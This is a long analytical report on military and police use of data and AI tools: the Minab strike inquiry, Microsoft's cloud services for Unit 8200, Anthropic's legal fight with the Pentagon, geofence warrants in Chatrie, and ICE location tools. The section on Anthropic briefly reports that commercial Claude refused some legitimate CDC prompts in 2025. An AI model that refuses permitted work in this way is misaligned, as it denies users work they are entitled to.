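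Recklessness means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, so the finding depends on what the people in charge knew. The warnings about old databases and the cuts to the staff whose job was to look for civilians support it. But a commander might sincerely have believed that the existing reviews were sufficient, and the mission had no access to American decision-makers or their files. Lawyers also disagree about whether recklessness is enough for this kind of crime. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted it for attacks on civilians, but the statute of the International Criminal Court, which neither the United States nor Iran has joined, generally requires intent and knowledge.

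### An unpublished investigation

The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March 2026 and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, came closest to an official admission on 19 May, when he said the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with American action. With that wording, he acknowledged a connection but did not accept responsibility for the deaths. In early July, more than 120 days after the strike, there was still "no final accounting", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026).

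More than 120 Democrats in Congress sent Hegseth a letter that named the Minab strike and asked how the military was limiting civilian casualties in Iran and what part AI played in choosing targets. On 13 July lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release its findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Jason Crow, a House Democrat, wrote again on 13 October and asked for a publication date by 26 October.

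Officials told Bloomberg in September that the report had been nearly complete for months. In October, people familiar with the matter said that senior Pentagon officials planned to withhold it until after the midterm elections of 3 November. The Pentagon said publicly that the incident was still under investigation. By 23 October it had not announced a release date, according to EconoTimes. It also has not said whether it disciplined anyone, whereas it had disclosed disciplinary action by the same stage after the Kunduz strike.

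The UN investigators wrote to Washington three times and received no reply, according to Shalev. Their report is not binding, though prosecutors could use its evidence in a later case. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility because the United States had left the Human Rights Council, which appointed the mission. The United States had left over what it described as anti-American rhetoric and antisemitism. A White House spokesperson said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The UN report also accuses Iran's government of crimes against humanity, so it is hard to dismiss as one-sided.

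If the Pentagon publishes its inquiry, the most useful parts would be the history of the database entry and the log of what Maven displayed about the school. A record of who approved the target and when would show whether anyone had the chance to refuse it. Officials could also say how many other first-day targets they have rechecked since the strike, and how many of those had incorrect database entries.

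## Suppliers: Microsoft and Israel's Unit 8200, Anthropic and the Pentagon

After the Minab strike, Palantir said it was not responsible for the data in its software. Companies that sell storage, software or AI models to an army often know little about how the army uses them. They rely mainly on a usage policy, the part of a contract that lists prohibited uses. Two recent disputes show how much such a policy can achieve. Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit after press reports that the unit was using them for mass surveillance. Anthropic, an American AI company, refused to drop two limits on military use of its model Claude, and the Pentagon excluded the company from defence work.

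### The archive of Palestinian calls

Israel has long intercepted Palestinians' phone calls, but officers once had to choose a person before they could record that person's conversations. In August 2025, Harry Davies and Yuval Abraham, the journalist behind the Lavender investigation, reported in The Guardian's *‘A million calls an hour’* that Unit 8200 had since 2022 stored recordings of millions of calls a day from Gaza and the West Bank on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The unit usually kept the recordings for about a month, and longer if it needed to, so officers could go back and listen to the calls of someone who had attracted no attention at the time.

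By July 2025 the Israeli military held 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. Some of the data may have belonged to other units. Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* gives up to 8,000 terabytes for the surveillance project. If that was all audio, it would be about 140 million hours, or roughly 27 hours for every Palestinian in the two territories, so the archive could cover most of the population.

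Three sources from the unit told The Guardian that the archive had helped officers prepare airstrikes. One said that before a strike on someone in a crowded area, officers would examine calls made by people nearby. The source did not say what the officers were looking for, but the calls could have served as verification, like the live sound that an officer described in *NAZA*. The army could also use the archive against people it had no prior reason to suspect. Another source said that when officers wanted to arrest someone but lacked a good enough reason, "that's where they find the excuse". Several sources said the archive had prevented deadly attacks on Israelis, though it did not prevent those of 7 October 2023.

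### What Microsoft knew

Yossi Sariel, then commander of Unit 8200, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021. According to Microsoft's internal records, Nadella supported gradually moving up to 70 per cent of the unit's data to Azure. Sariel apparently spoke of "sensitive workloads" and did not mention phone calls. Microsoft says that Nadella attended only the last ten minutes and that nobody discussed what the data contained.

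Other employees seem to have known more. The leaked documents suggest that engineers expected the data to include audio files. Some staff in Israel, including former members of Unit 8200, appear to have understood the purpose. If so, Microsoft's Israeli office had information that its headquarters lacked or did not seek. Security clearances may have contributed, because they can prevent employees from telling their managers what a customer is doing. Microsoft has since promised to review how it handles clearances outside the United States.

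Microsoft's first review failed to find the archive. In May 2025, three months before the Guardian's report, Microsoft (2025) said it had found "no evidence to date" that the Israeli military had used its cloud or AI products to target or harm people in Gaza. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and read internal documents. But the finding was weak evidence that no harm had occurred, because Microsoft, by its own account, could not see how customers used its software on their own servers or what the Israeli defence ministry did on other companies' clouds.

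Microsoft then hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review, which produced a different result within six weeks. The investigators examined Microsoft's own accounts, documents and messages without opening the ministry's files. They found evidence that supported parts of the article, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. These findings are hard to reconcile with the Israeli army's statement, made after the article appeared, that Microsoft had not worked with it on storing or processing data.

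In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thanked the newspaper, whose sources had information that the company could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers. A promise not to read customers' files protects intelligence agencies just as it protects hospitals and newspapers. Microsoft could have found the storage records without breaking that promise, but it did not look for them until a leak prompted it to.

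### What the withdrawal covered

On 25 September 2025, Microsoft announced that it had disabled some of the Israeli Ministry of Defense's subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services. It acted under its ban on mass surveillance of civilians and made no finding about airstrikes. Its cybersecurity work for Israel continued. According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in 2026, the company still supplies the ministry with software, professional services, and cloud and AI services, including translation.

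Unit 8200 had probably moved the archive before Microsoft acted. According to the Guardian report excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*, the unit appears to have transferred the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, and intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the army responded to the newspaper's questions. Microsoft's withdrawal ended its part in the project but seems only to have inconvenienced the unit.

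A supplier has more influence before it signs a contract, when it can ask what the customer wants the storage for and can more easily refuse. Microsoft says it is strengthening these early checks for national security customers, and it has given employees an anonymous way to report misuse. It has also shown that it can judge individual requests. When it gave Israel emergency help to rescue hostages in the weeks after 7 October, it approved some requests and denied others.

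### Claims against suppliers

The people whose calls the unit recorded gained no right to compensation from the withdrawal. A usage policy is an agreement between a company and its customer, so outsiders normally cannot sue when the customer breaks it. Under the UN's principles on business and human rights, which Microsoft says it follows, companies should address harm that they cause, contribute to or are linked to through their customers, but the principles are not binding. The International Criminal Court can try individuals but not companies. Its statute generally requires that an accomplice acted for the purpose of facilitating the crime, so a manager who merely suspected misuse would be hard to convict.

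Campaigners have therefore turned to regulators and shareholders. In December 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties asked Ireland's data protection regulator to investigate Microsoft's handling of the Palestinian data. At Microsoft's annual meeting the same month, investors voted down a shareholder proposal for a report on the company's human rights checks.

### Anthropic's two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in November 2024 through a partnership with Palantir, according to *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare".

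The dispute is unusually well documented because the two sides agreed on most of the facts in court. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes Anthropic's limits as purely contractual. Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, enforce its policy by technical means or shut down a model after delivery. Its limit on surveillance would not have protected Palestinians or any other foreigners, whereas Microsoft's applies to civilians everywhere.

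In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible that existing law does not address. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) gives an example of this gap. The Defense Intelligence Agency has bought smartphone location data from commercial brokers. Much of the data that agencies buy this way may concern Americans, and Toh and Ayoub think it should require a warrant. With a capable model, an agency could turn such purchases into patterns of life for millions of people while regarding each step as lawful.

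On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both dangerous to the military and essential to it. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

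### The Pentagon's argument

Pentagon spokesperson Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in the uses Anthropic prohibited: mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The Pentagon objected to a company setting those limits. In a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Todd Blanche, a senior Justice Department official, wrote that military authority belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company".

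Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said the company's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a limit. If his account is accurate, an officer facing an attack might have had to wait for the company's answer. But a call would have been needed only for the two prohibited uses, and the judge found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions.

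Michael also wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. In its briefs, the government cited a 2025 incident in which the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The incident shows that a supplier's safeguards can obstruct legitimate government work. However, the agency was not using the version built for national security customers, and nothing in the record suggests that Anthropic caused the refusals deliberately.

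### Measures and rulings

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. He formally designated it a supply chain risk on 3 March, and the Pentagon then ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days. The government's lawyers later described narrower effects in court, saying contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

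Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, with conflicting results.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| March | Federal district court, California | Temporarily blocked measures against Anthropic |
| 8 April | Federal appeals court, Washington | Refused to suspend the designation during the case |
| 27 August | Federal district court, California | Ruled for Anthropic on most claims |
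| 25 September | Federal appeals court, Washington | Upheld the designation under the second law, by 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and misused the first law. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin noted that Michael had emailed Amodei on 4 March, a day after the designation, saying they were "very close" to a deal. She accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

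The Washington majority gave more weight to the government's judgement on national security. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen Henderson, who had written the ruling against the journalist Bilal Abdul Kareem, dissented.

The technical evidence limits what the Pentagon could reasonably fear. A delivered model does not change, so any manipulation would have to come in a later version, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test before use. Tests can miss a refusal that occurs only in rare circumstances, and the majority could reasonably worry more about a company that had declared some military uses unacceptable. But the Pentagon could have dealt with that risk by buying from another supplier. Axios' *Government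 doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said it had chosen the designation over a milder measure because it had to act quickly.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Meanwhile, the September ruling lets the Pentagon keep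 removing Claude.

### Claude inside Maven

Neither of Anthropic's limits would have prevented the use of Claude in preparing a strike like the one on Minab. A ban on lethal autonomous warfare covers weapons or systems that select and attack targets without a person's decision, but with Maven, a person approves the strike. In Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine*, Katrina Manson says that Maven's language models do not find targets in images but speed up the steps that lead to a decision. A model could summarise reports on a building or help rank targets without breaching the ban, even if the officer who approved the strike looked at the result for only a few seconds.

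In June 2026 The Next Web reported that Amodei, commenting on the Minab strike, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. His uncertainty is credible because Anthropic cannot see the military's prompts. For the same reason, the company cannot tell whether Claude contributed to a mistake, or correct the fault in a later version, unless the Pentagon or Palantir chooses to share the records.

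### Company limits and public oversight

The best argument for supplier limits is that public oversight of military AI is weak. Toh and Ayoub report that Congress and the public often cannot learn which systems the Pentagon uses or how well they work, and that the Pentagon has sharply cut its testing of major weapons systems. A developer may know about failures that its customer has not yet encountered. It can also refuse to sell a product for a purpose it considers unsafe, as suppliers of other dangerous goods do.

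But nobody elected the company's executives, who can change their policies for commercial reasons. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that armed forces face too much uncertainty when the supplier of an essential system "reserves control over lawful military uses". Thayer filed a brief for the government, but the concern is reasonable, especially if a supplier could interrupt a service during an operation. Microsoft can do this by switching off a cloud subscription, but Anthropic could not switch off a model it had already delivered, so the concern applied less to Claude than the Pentagon suggested.

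Competition further weakens the limits that suppliers set. Unit 8200 reportedly planned to move its archive to Amazon, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. A legislature could set limits that bind every supplier and the armed forces. It could also require the military to log how it uses each model and give those logs to an inspector with the necessary clearance. Such an inspector could have established whether Claude had any part in the Minab strike, and Anthropic would not have gained control over military operations.

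## Geofence warrants and Chatrie v. United States

Google had far more control over how American police used its location data than Anthropic had over the Pentagon's use of Claude, because only Google's staff could search the data. For about a decade, police could use geofence warrants to ask Google which phones had been near a crime scene. The company received its first in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020, according to *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court's first ruling on the technique. The court held that police conduct a search under the Constitution when they obtain such data, but it did not decide whether the warrant in the case was valid.

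The data came from Location History, a Google setting that logged a phone's position about every two minutes, even when nobody was using the phone. It combined satellite positioning with signals from Wi-Fi networks, Bluetooth beacons and phone masts. The setting was off by default, but Google repeatedly prompted people to turn it on, and more than 500 million did.

### The credit union robbery

On 20 May 2019 an armed man took $195,000 from a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, and left on foot. Security video showed him holding what looked like a phone to his face. Detective Hylton followed up tips about two men, cleared both and then turned to Google. The most detailed account of his investigation comes from the federal trial judge, Lauck (2022), in *United States v. Chatrie*.

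Hylton drew a circle with a radius of 150 metres around the credit union. It covered about seven hectares, including a neighbouring church and its car park. He wanted data on every device that had been inside between 4.20 and 5.20 that afternoon. On 14 June he took the application to a local magistrate, David Bishop, who had completed his probation in the post three months earlier. It was apparently Bishop's first geofence warrant. According to Hylton, Bishop read and signed it without asking questions.

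The warrant followed a three-step procedure that Google had developed with the Justice Department. Google first searched the records of everyone who used Location History and sent Hylton an anonymous list of 19 users, with 210 location points. Hylton was then supposed to shorten the list, and Google would show him where the remaining devices had gone over two hours, inside the circle or anywhere else. After he shortened the list again, Google would identify the remaining users.

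Hylton first asked for the wider movements and identities of all 19 users, although he thought that nine of them fitted the robbery better than the rest. After a Google employee told him that the request did not follow the warrant, he limited it to the movements of those nine.

| Stage | What Google supplied | Who chose the people | Did a judge see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application, 14 June | Nothing yet | Nobody; Hylton chose the place and time | Yes, Bishop approved it |
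| First list | Anonymous positions of 19 users inside the circle over one hour | Everyone whose estimated position fell inside | Bishop had approved the terms but did not see the list |
| Wider movements | Anonymous movements of nine users over two hours, anywhere | Hylton, after Google objected to all 19 | No |
| Identities, 11 July | Account details of three users | Hylton | No |
| Further request, 12 July | Nothing; Google refused | Hylton wanted more on one of the three | No |

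Hylton also had to report to a court what he had collected. He filed that report on 19 June, the day before he sent the warrant to Google, and described what he had seized only as "Data". The court's file did not show how many people's movements he obtained.

One of the three users was Okello Chatrie. His phone had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and headed towards a residential area straight afterwards. The police used the location data as a lead and verified it with other evidence. In his Supreme Court dissent, Justice Samuel Alito mentions a gun matching one used in the robbery, nearly $100,000 in bands that bore the teller's signature, and a confession.

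### People outside the circle

Google counted a device as inside the geofence circle if its estimated coordinates fell there, however uncertain the estimate was. It gave each estimate an error radius, but the device had only about a 68 per cent chance of being within that radius.

The largest radius in the Midlothian data was about 387 metres. That circle had nearly seven times the area of the geofence and included a restaurant, a hotel, a block of flats and a home for older people. If the estimated position had been at the centre of the geofence, and the errors followed a bell-shaped curve in every direction, the chance that the phone was inside the geofence would have been about 16 per cent. With a radius of 20 metres, the phone would almost certainly have been inside. Google gave the police these radii, so an officer could have discounted the doubtful points, but the warrant did not require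 it.

The defence called one user "Mr. Blue". His phone left a nearby apartment complex and appeared inside the geofence 17 minutes before the robbery. Twenty-seven seconds later it appeared on a road outside. The defence's expert thought Mr. Blue might have just driven past. The police still received two hours of his movements, including a stop at another home. Data on other users showed them at a hospital and near a school. The expert said he could probably identify such people by combining their locations with tax records and social media, so removing their names did not make the data anonymous.

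A search can also miss the culprit. Only about a third of active Google users worldwide had turned on Location History, though the share in the United States was probably higher because that figure includes countries where the feature was illegal. If the robber was a typical user, the police had perhaps a one-in-three chance, or somewhat better, of finding his phone. When a search misses the culprit, the police still get a list of possible suspects, all of whom are innocent.

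### Jorge Molina and Zachary McCoy

In March 2018 someone shot Joseph Knight dead as he rode his bicycle home in Avondale, Arizona. Video showed a white Honda, but not its number plate or driver, according to CrimeOnline's *Cops use man's smartphone location to falsely accuse and jail him* (2019). The police got a warrant for Google data on devices that had passed through the area, and Google identified four. One belonged to Jorge Molina, and the vehicle register showed he owned a white Honda. 12News, a Phoenix television station, reported that on the evening after the shooting he had also searched for news of shootings in Avondale.

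On 13 December 2018, four officers arrested Molina, then 23, at the warehouse where he worked, according to Phoenix New Times' *Avondale Man Sues After Google Data Leads to Wrongful Arrest for Murder*. A police spokesman said the pieces of information "together combined gave us probable cause", FOX 10 Phoenix reported in *Suspect released in Joe Knight murder case; Avondale PD investigation continues*. Molina spent nearly a week in jail.

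Molina says he later learned that Google's data had shown him in two places that night, because his account was logged in on his own phone and on someone else's. He told ABC15 (*Valley man suing Avondale police for false arrest*) that his mother's former boyfriend used to take his car without permission. The police later said they had probable cause to arrest the former boyfriend.

If Molina's account is right, the police could have seen from the data they already had that his devices were in two places at once, so at least one was not with him. The next step would have been to establish which phone was near the shooting, who carried it and who else drove the Honda. The detectives had nine months between the murder and the arrest to do this. They seem to have treated the phone and the car as independent evidence against Molina, but someone close to him could have had access to both.

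Zachary McCoy became a burglary suspect because of location data from his phone. In March 2019 he was cycling around his neighbourhood in Gainesville, Florida, and recording the ride with an exercise app. He passed a house three times within an hour on the day it was burgled, according to Engadget's *Google location data led police to investigate an innocent cyclist* (2020). His lawyer said nothing else connected him to the crime. The location data appears to have been accurate, and the mistake was to treat repeated passes as suspicious.

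McCoy often rode loops around the area, according to The Markup's *What Are Geofence Warrants?* (2020). Records from other days would probably have shown the same pattern, but the police, who never arrested McCoy, would have had to examine more of an innocent man's movements to get them. A witness, fingerprints or stolen property would have been a better check.

### Carpenter and the third-party doctrine

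The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches. Since 1967 the courts have generally held that the police carry out a search when they intrude on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. In the 1970s the Supreme Court made a large exception, known as the third-party doctrine, for information that people voluntarily give to a company, such as the cheques they pass through a bank or the phone numbers they dial. The police could obtain such records without a warrant based on probable cause.

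In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply the third-party doctrine to records of which masts a robbery suspect's phone had used. The police had made his phone companies hand over the records without a warrant. The court held that obtaining seven days of these records was a search. It reasoned that people do not really choose to share them, because they carry their phones almost everywhere and cannot avoid creating the records.

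That decision did not settle Chatrie's case because the justices had not addressed periods shorter than seven days or requests for every phone in an area. Lauck held in 2022 that the geofence warrant was invalid, but she let prosecutors use the evidence because the police had relied on the warrant in good faith. In 2024 a three-judge panel of the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and nearby states, ruled 2–1 that no search had occurred. The full court split 7–7 on that question in 2025 and upheld the result in one sentence.

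### The ruling of 29 June 2026

The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that obtaining Chatrie's Location History was a search. Justice Elena Kagan wrote the majority opinion, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justices Sonia Sotomayor, Brett Kavanaugh and Ketanji Brown Jackson. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result for different reasons. Justices Alito, Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett dissented.

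Kagan argued that Location History is more revealing than the records in *Carpenter*. Those records located the suspect about 101 times a day, to within an area of one-eighth to four square miles. Google could log a phone 720 times a day, place it within about 20 metres and estimate which floor it was on. The police could also look back at any place they chose, even if they had suspected no one at the time.

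The government argued that two hours of data revealed too little to count as a search. Kagan replied that even a short record can show a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally. After the event, the police can also pick the most useful hours, so a time limit does little to restrict them. At the hearing the government conceded that tracking someone into a private home for two hours would probably be a search. This concession weakened its case, because the police cannot know in advance where a phone has been.

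The government stressed, in its argument on the third-party doctrine, that users had chosen to turn on Location History. Kagan answered that Google had warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" without it, and had not told them in the prompt how often it would record their location. She wrote that almost everything people do on a smartphone, including sending an email or saving a photo, involves a similar choice, and that they do not give up their privacy by doing "the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

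Alito thought the court should not have taken the case because Google had already changed its system and the evidence would almost certainly remain admissible under the good-faith rule, whatever the court decided. He also argued that Chatrie had given his location to Google much as a customer gives information to a bank, and that *Carpenter* covered only long, comprehensive records that people could not avoid creating. Thomas joined only the part of Alito's dissent about whether to take the case. Barrett joined most of the rest, and wrote separately that she accepted *Carpenter* but thought Chatrie had voluntarily disclosed his public movements.

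Alito's objection about bank records is hard to answer. Card payments can reveal a person's doctor, religion and politics, and few people can live without a bank. The privacy blog TeachPrivacy similarly criticizes Kagan's reasoning, noting that phones and banks were already indispensable when the court created the doctrine. Kagan's better distinction is that Location History works as a personal journal, which users can consult and edit. Gorsuch built his opinion on a similar idea. He would treat the records as Chatrie's property, which Google stored for him, and avoid asking what privacy people reasonably expect.

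### Whether the warrant was valid

A search can still be lawful if a valid warrant authorises it. The police must show probable cause, a fair probability that they will find evidence of a crime. The warrant must also describe what they may search and take, a requirement called particularity. Kagan left the Fourth Circuit to decide whether each step in the Midlothian search met both tests. The Fourth Circuit does not appear to have ruled since the case returned to it.

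The government argued that the police needed to show only that Google probably had data that would help solve the crime. Lauck required grounds to suspect every user whose data the police obtained, because being near a crime does not make someone a suspect. If the robber was one of the users in each group, the average chance of guilt was about 5 per cent among the 19, 11 per cent among the nine and 33 per cent among the three.

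Few geofence warrants could meet Lauck's standard, although she declined to say that none could. Kagan's summary of the law may help the government defend the first list, since it cites a case that allowed police to search premises whose owner was not a suspect. The later steps are harder to defend. The warrant said only that officers would "attempt to narrow down" the list by comparing the data with what they knew of the crime, without specifying how many people they had to remove or what made a device suspicious. Jackson, joined by Sotomayor, wrote that these steps were clearly unconstitutional because officers could obtain more sensitive data without justifying the request to a magistrate.

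### After Google's change

In July 2025 Google began storing Location History on users' devices instead of on its servers. The company says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for this data. It had announced the change after the Fourth Circuit first heard Chatrie's case, according to ZwillGen, an American law firm. The police may still find the history on a phone they seize, but they need a suspect before they can seize one.

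Apple, Lyft, Snapchat and Uber have also received geofence warrants, although a Fourth Circuit judge wrote in 2025 that only Google was known to respond. The closest substitute is a "tower dump", in which a phone company lists every phone that connected to particular cell towers during a certain period. It does not depend on an optional setting, so it may include a culprit whom Google would have missed. But towers locate phones far less precisely and serve large areas, so the police receive data on many more bystanders.

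Tower dumps work best for a series of crimes. Lauck describes an investigation of six robberies in which the police looked for a phone number that had appeared near all of them. If 5,000 phones were near the first robbery and one in 100 of those was near each later one by chance, about 50 innocent phones would remain after the second robbery and probably none after the third. More would remain if the robberies were close together, because the same residents and commuters would be near several of them.

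Judges had begun to refuse some of these requests before the Supreme Court ruled. EDRM's *En Banc Fourth Circuit Geofence Decision is Splintered* mentions tower-dump warrants that failed in early 2025 because of earlier geofence decisions. The 2026 ruling appears to require a warrant for tower dumps too, since Kagan wrote that obtaining historical phone location data is a search whether the data comes from Google or from cell towers. Emergencies remain an exception to the warrant requirement. Government agencies also buy location data from commercial brokers.

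### What a judge's approval adds

A magistrate is independent of the investigation and has no stake in solving the crime. Officers must give their reasons under oath before they get the data, so they cannot invent a justification to fit what they find. The application also leaves a record that a defendant can challenge later. American officers do not need a magistrate's approval to stop a car after a number-plate alert, and no judge reviewed JSOC's drone targets.

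Bishop could have asked for a smaller circle, a shorter period or the exclusion of devices with a large error radius. He could also have required Hylton to return for approval before obtaining the wider movements, and again before Google named anyone. In 2021, a federal court in Washington approved a geofence warrant that required investigators to return before Google identified any users. These extra steps would have taken more time, but Hylton was not in a hurry, since he applied more than three weeks after the robbery.

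When a magistrate approves the first application, Google has not yet searched its data, so the magistrate cannot tell whether a location fix is correct or whether someone has lent a phone or logged in on another person's device. If officers must return with the results, a judge can ask about error radii and other explanations for a person's movements, but normally sees only what the officers submit. A judge in Molina's case could have noticed that his account was in two places only if the detectives had included both locations. Judicial approval therefore mainly checks whether the police have good enough reasons to search, and someone still has to verify that they have found the right person.

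Google's employee provided the most effective review in the Midlothian case. Jackson noted that the police narrowed their list of 19 only because the company insisted. But Google had no fixed rule on how far the police had to narrow it, and it does not seem to have asked Hylton why he chose those nine users. Its staff were protecting customers' privacy and had no evidence about the robbery. A company can also stop reviewing requests whenever it likes, as Google in effect did when it moved the data.

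### Remedies for people wrongly identified

A defendant can ask a court to exclude evidence from an unlawful search. Chatrie is unlikely to succeed, because courts usually admit evidence obtained under a defective warrant if the police reasonably relied on it. A defendant can overcome that rule by showing that the magistrate rubber-stamped the application. Bishop asked no questions, but Lauck still declined to exclude the evidence.

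Innocent people have no trial at which to object, and they often do not know that the police had their data. Lauck called this a "right without a remedy". Google did notify McCoy, by email in January 2020, before releasing his details. Techdirt's *Florida PD's Reverse Warrant Leads To Innocent Man Being Targeted* quotes NBC News as reporting that he had seven days to go to court and block the release. He hired a lawyer, and the authorities withdrew the warrant. According to the privacy association IAPP, his lawyer told NBC News that this protected McCoy but left no ruling that could help anyone else.

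Molina sued over his arrest, but it is unclear how the case ended. Such claims can be hard to win because the police need only have had probable cause at the time, even if the person turns out to be innocent.

Lauck urged legislatures to act and pointed to a New York bill that would have banned geofence warrants. A less drastic law could require the police to delete the data of people they had cleared and, once it would no longer endanger the investigation, to notify everyone whose location data they had obtained.

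## Location tools in American immigration arrests

Detective Hylton had to go to a magistrate before Google would search its records for him. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), rarely needs a judge's approval to arrest someone, because deportation is a civil matter and the agency's own officials can sign its arrest warrants. ICE detained more than 610,000 people between President Trump's return to office in January 2025 and August 2026. About 80 per cent of them were arrested inside the country, according to a Marshall Project analysis cited in *ICE hit with nationwide class action over withheld passports, work permits* (Rahman, 2026). That is roughly 850 interior arrests a day.

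### ELITE and its address score

ELITE is a Palantir app that helps officers decide where to look. It fills a map with possible deportation targets, opens a dossier on each person and gives a "confidence score" for their current address, as 404 Media's *‘ELITE’* reported in January 2026. An extract from the user guide, published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, describes the app's purpose as "identifying and prioritizing high-value targets".

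According to EFF, some of the addresses come from the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Medicaid usually renews enrolment once a year, so an address in its records can easily be many months old. Other addresses come from ICE's own records. *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, an entry in DHS's public inventory of AI systems, dates ELITE's introduction to 7 June 2025 and states that commercial language models extract addresses from criminal records and warrants. The entry gives no accuracy figure and no age limit for addresses.

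An ICE officer testifying in an Oregon court case compared ELITE to Google Maps and said it plotted people with an "immigration nexus". That could mean any earlier contact with the immigration authorities, so the map could include people who entered lawfully and later became citizens. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* reports testimony that ELITE's leads were, "generally speaking", "not accurate".

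A high address score is easy to misread. Suppose that 80 per cent of people with a score of 80 live at the listed address, which DHS has not demonstrated. If those who live there are at home on 70 per cent of mornings, an officer who knocks in the morning has a 56 per cent chance of finding the right person at home. If that person lives with three other adults, someone else will probably open the door. The score also has no bearing on whether the government may deport the person.

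### Webloc and number plates

Webloc shows which phones were in a chosen area at a chosen time and where else they have been. ICE bought Webloc and a social media monitoring tool for $2 million in September 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. The seller is Penlink, an American company that merged with Webloc's Israeli developer, Cobwebs Technologies, in 2023. *Uncovering Webloc* (2026), by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, traces the data to consumer apps and digital advertising and estimates that the system monitors hundreds of millions of people.

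Webloc lets an officer follow phones from a neighbourhood to their owners' homes or workplaces, according to 404 Media's *Inside ICE’s Tool to Monitor Phones in Entire Neighborhoods*. Officers can search the data themselves, without going through a company employee who might object, as a Google employee did with Hylton.

In a document quoted by The Independent, ICE proposed buying tools that process "billions of daily location signals". The signals arrive unevenly because apps record a phone's location at different intervals. Each signal carries an advertising ID instead of a name. An officer can try to identify a phone's owner by matching its overnight location to an address record, but in a shared home this may point to a relative or a lodger. Webloc's role in particular arrests is unknown, and members of Congress were still asking in March 2026 how ICE had used such data.

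Officers can also use number plates to identify people from a location. For years, ICE has paid for access to a commercial network of plate readers, which combines sightings from police cameras with those from repossession companies' vehicles. A sighting shows where a car was, perhaps months earlier. Officers can then find the registered owner in the vehicle register, but that person may have sold the car or lent it to someone.

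### Mobile Fortify

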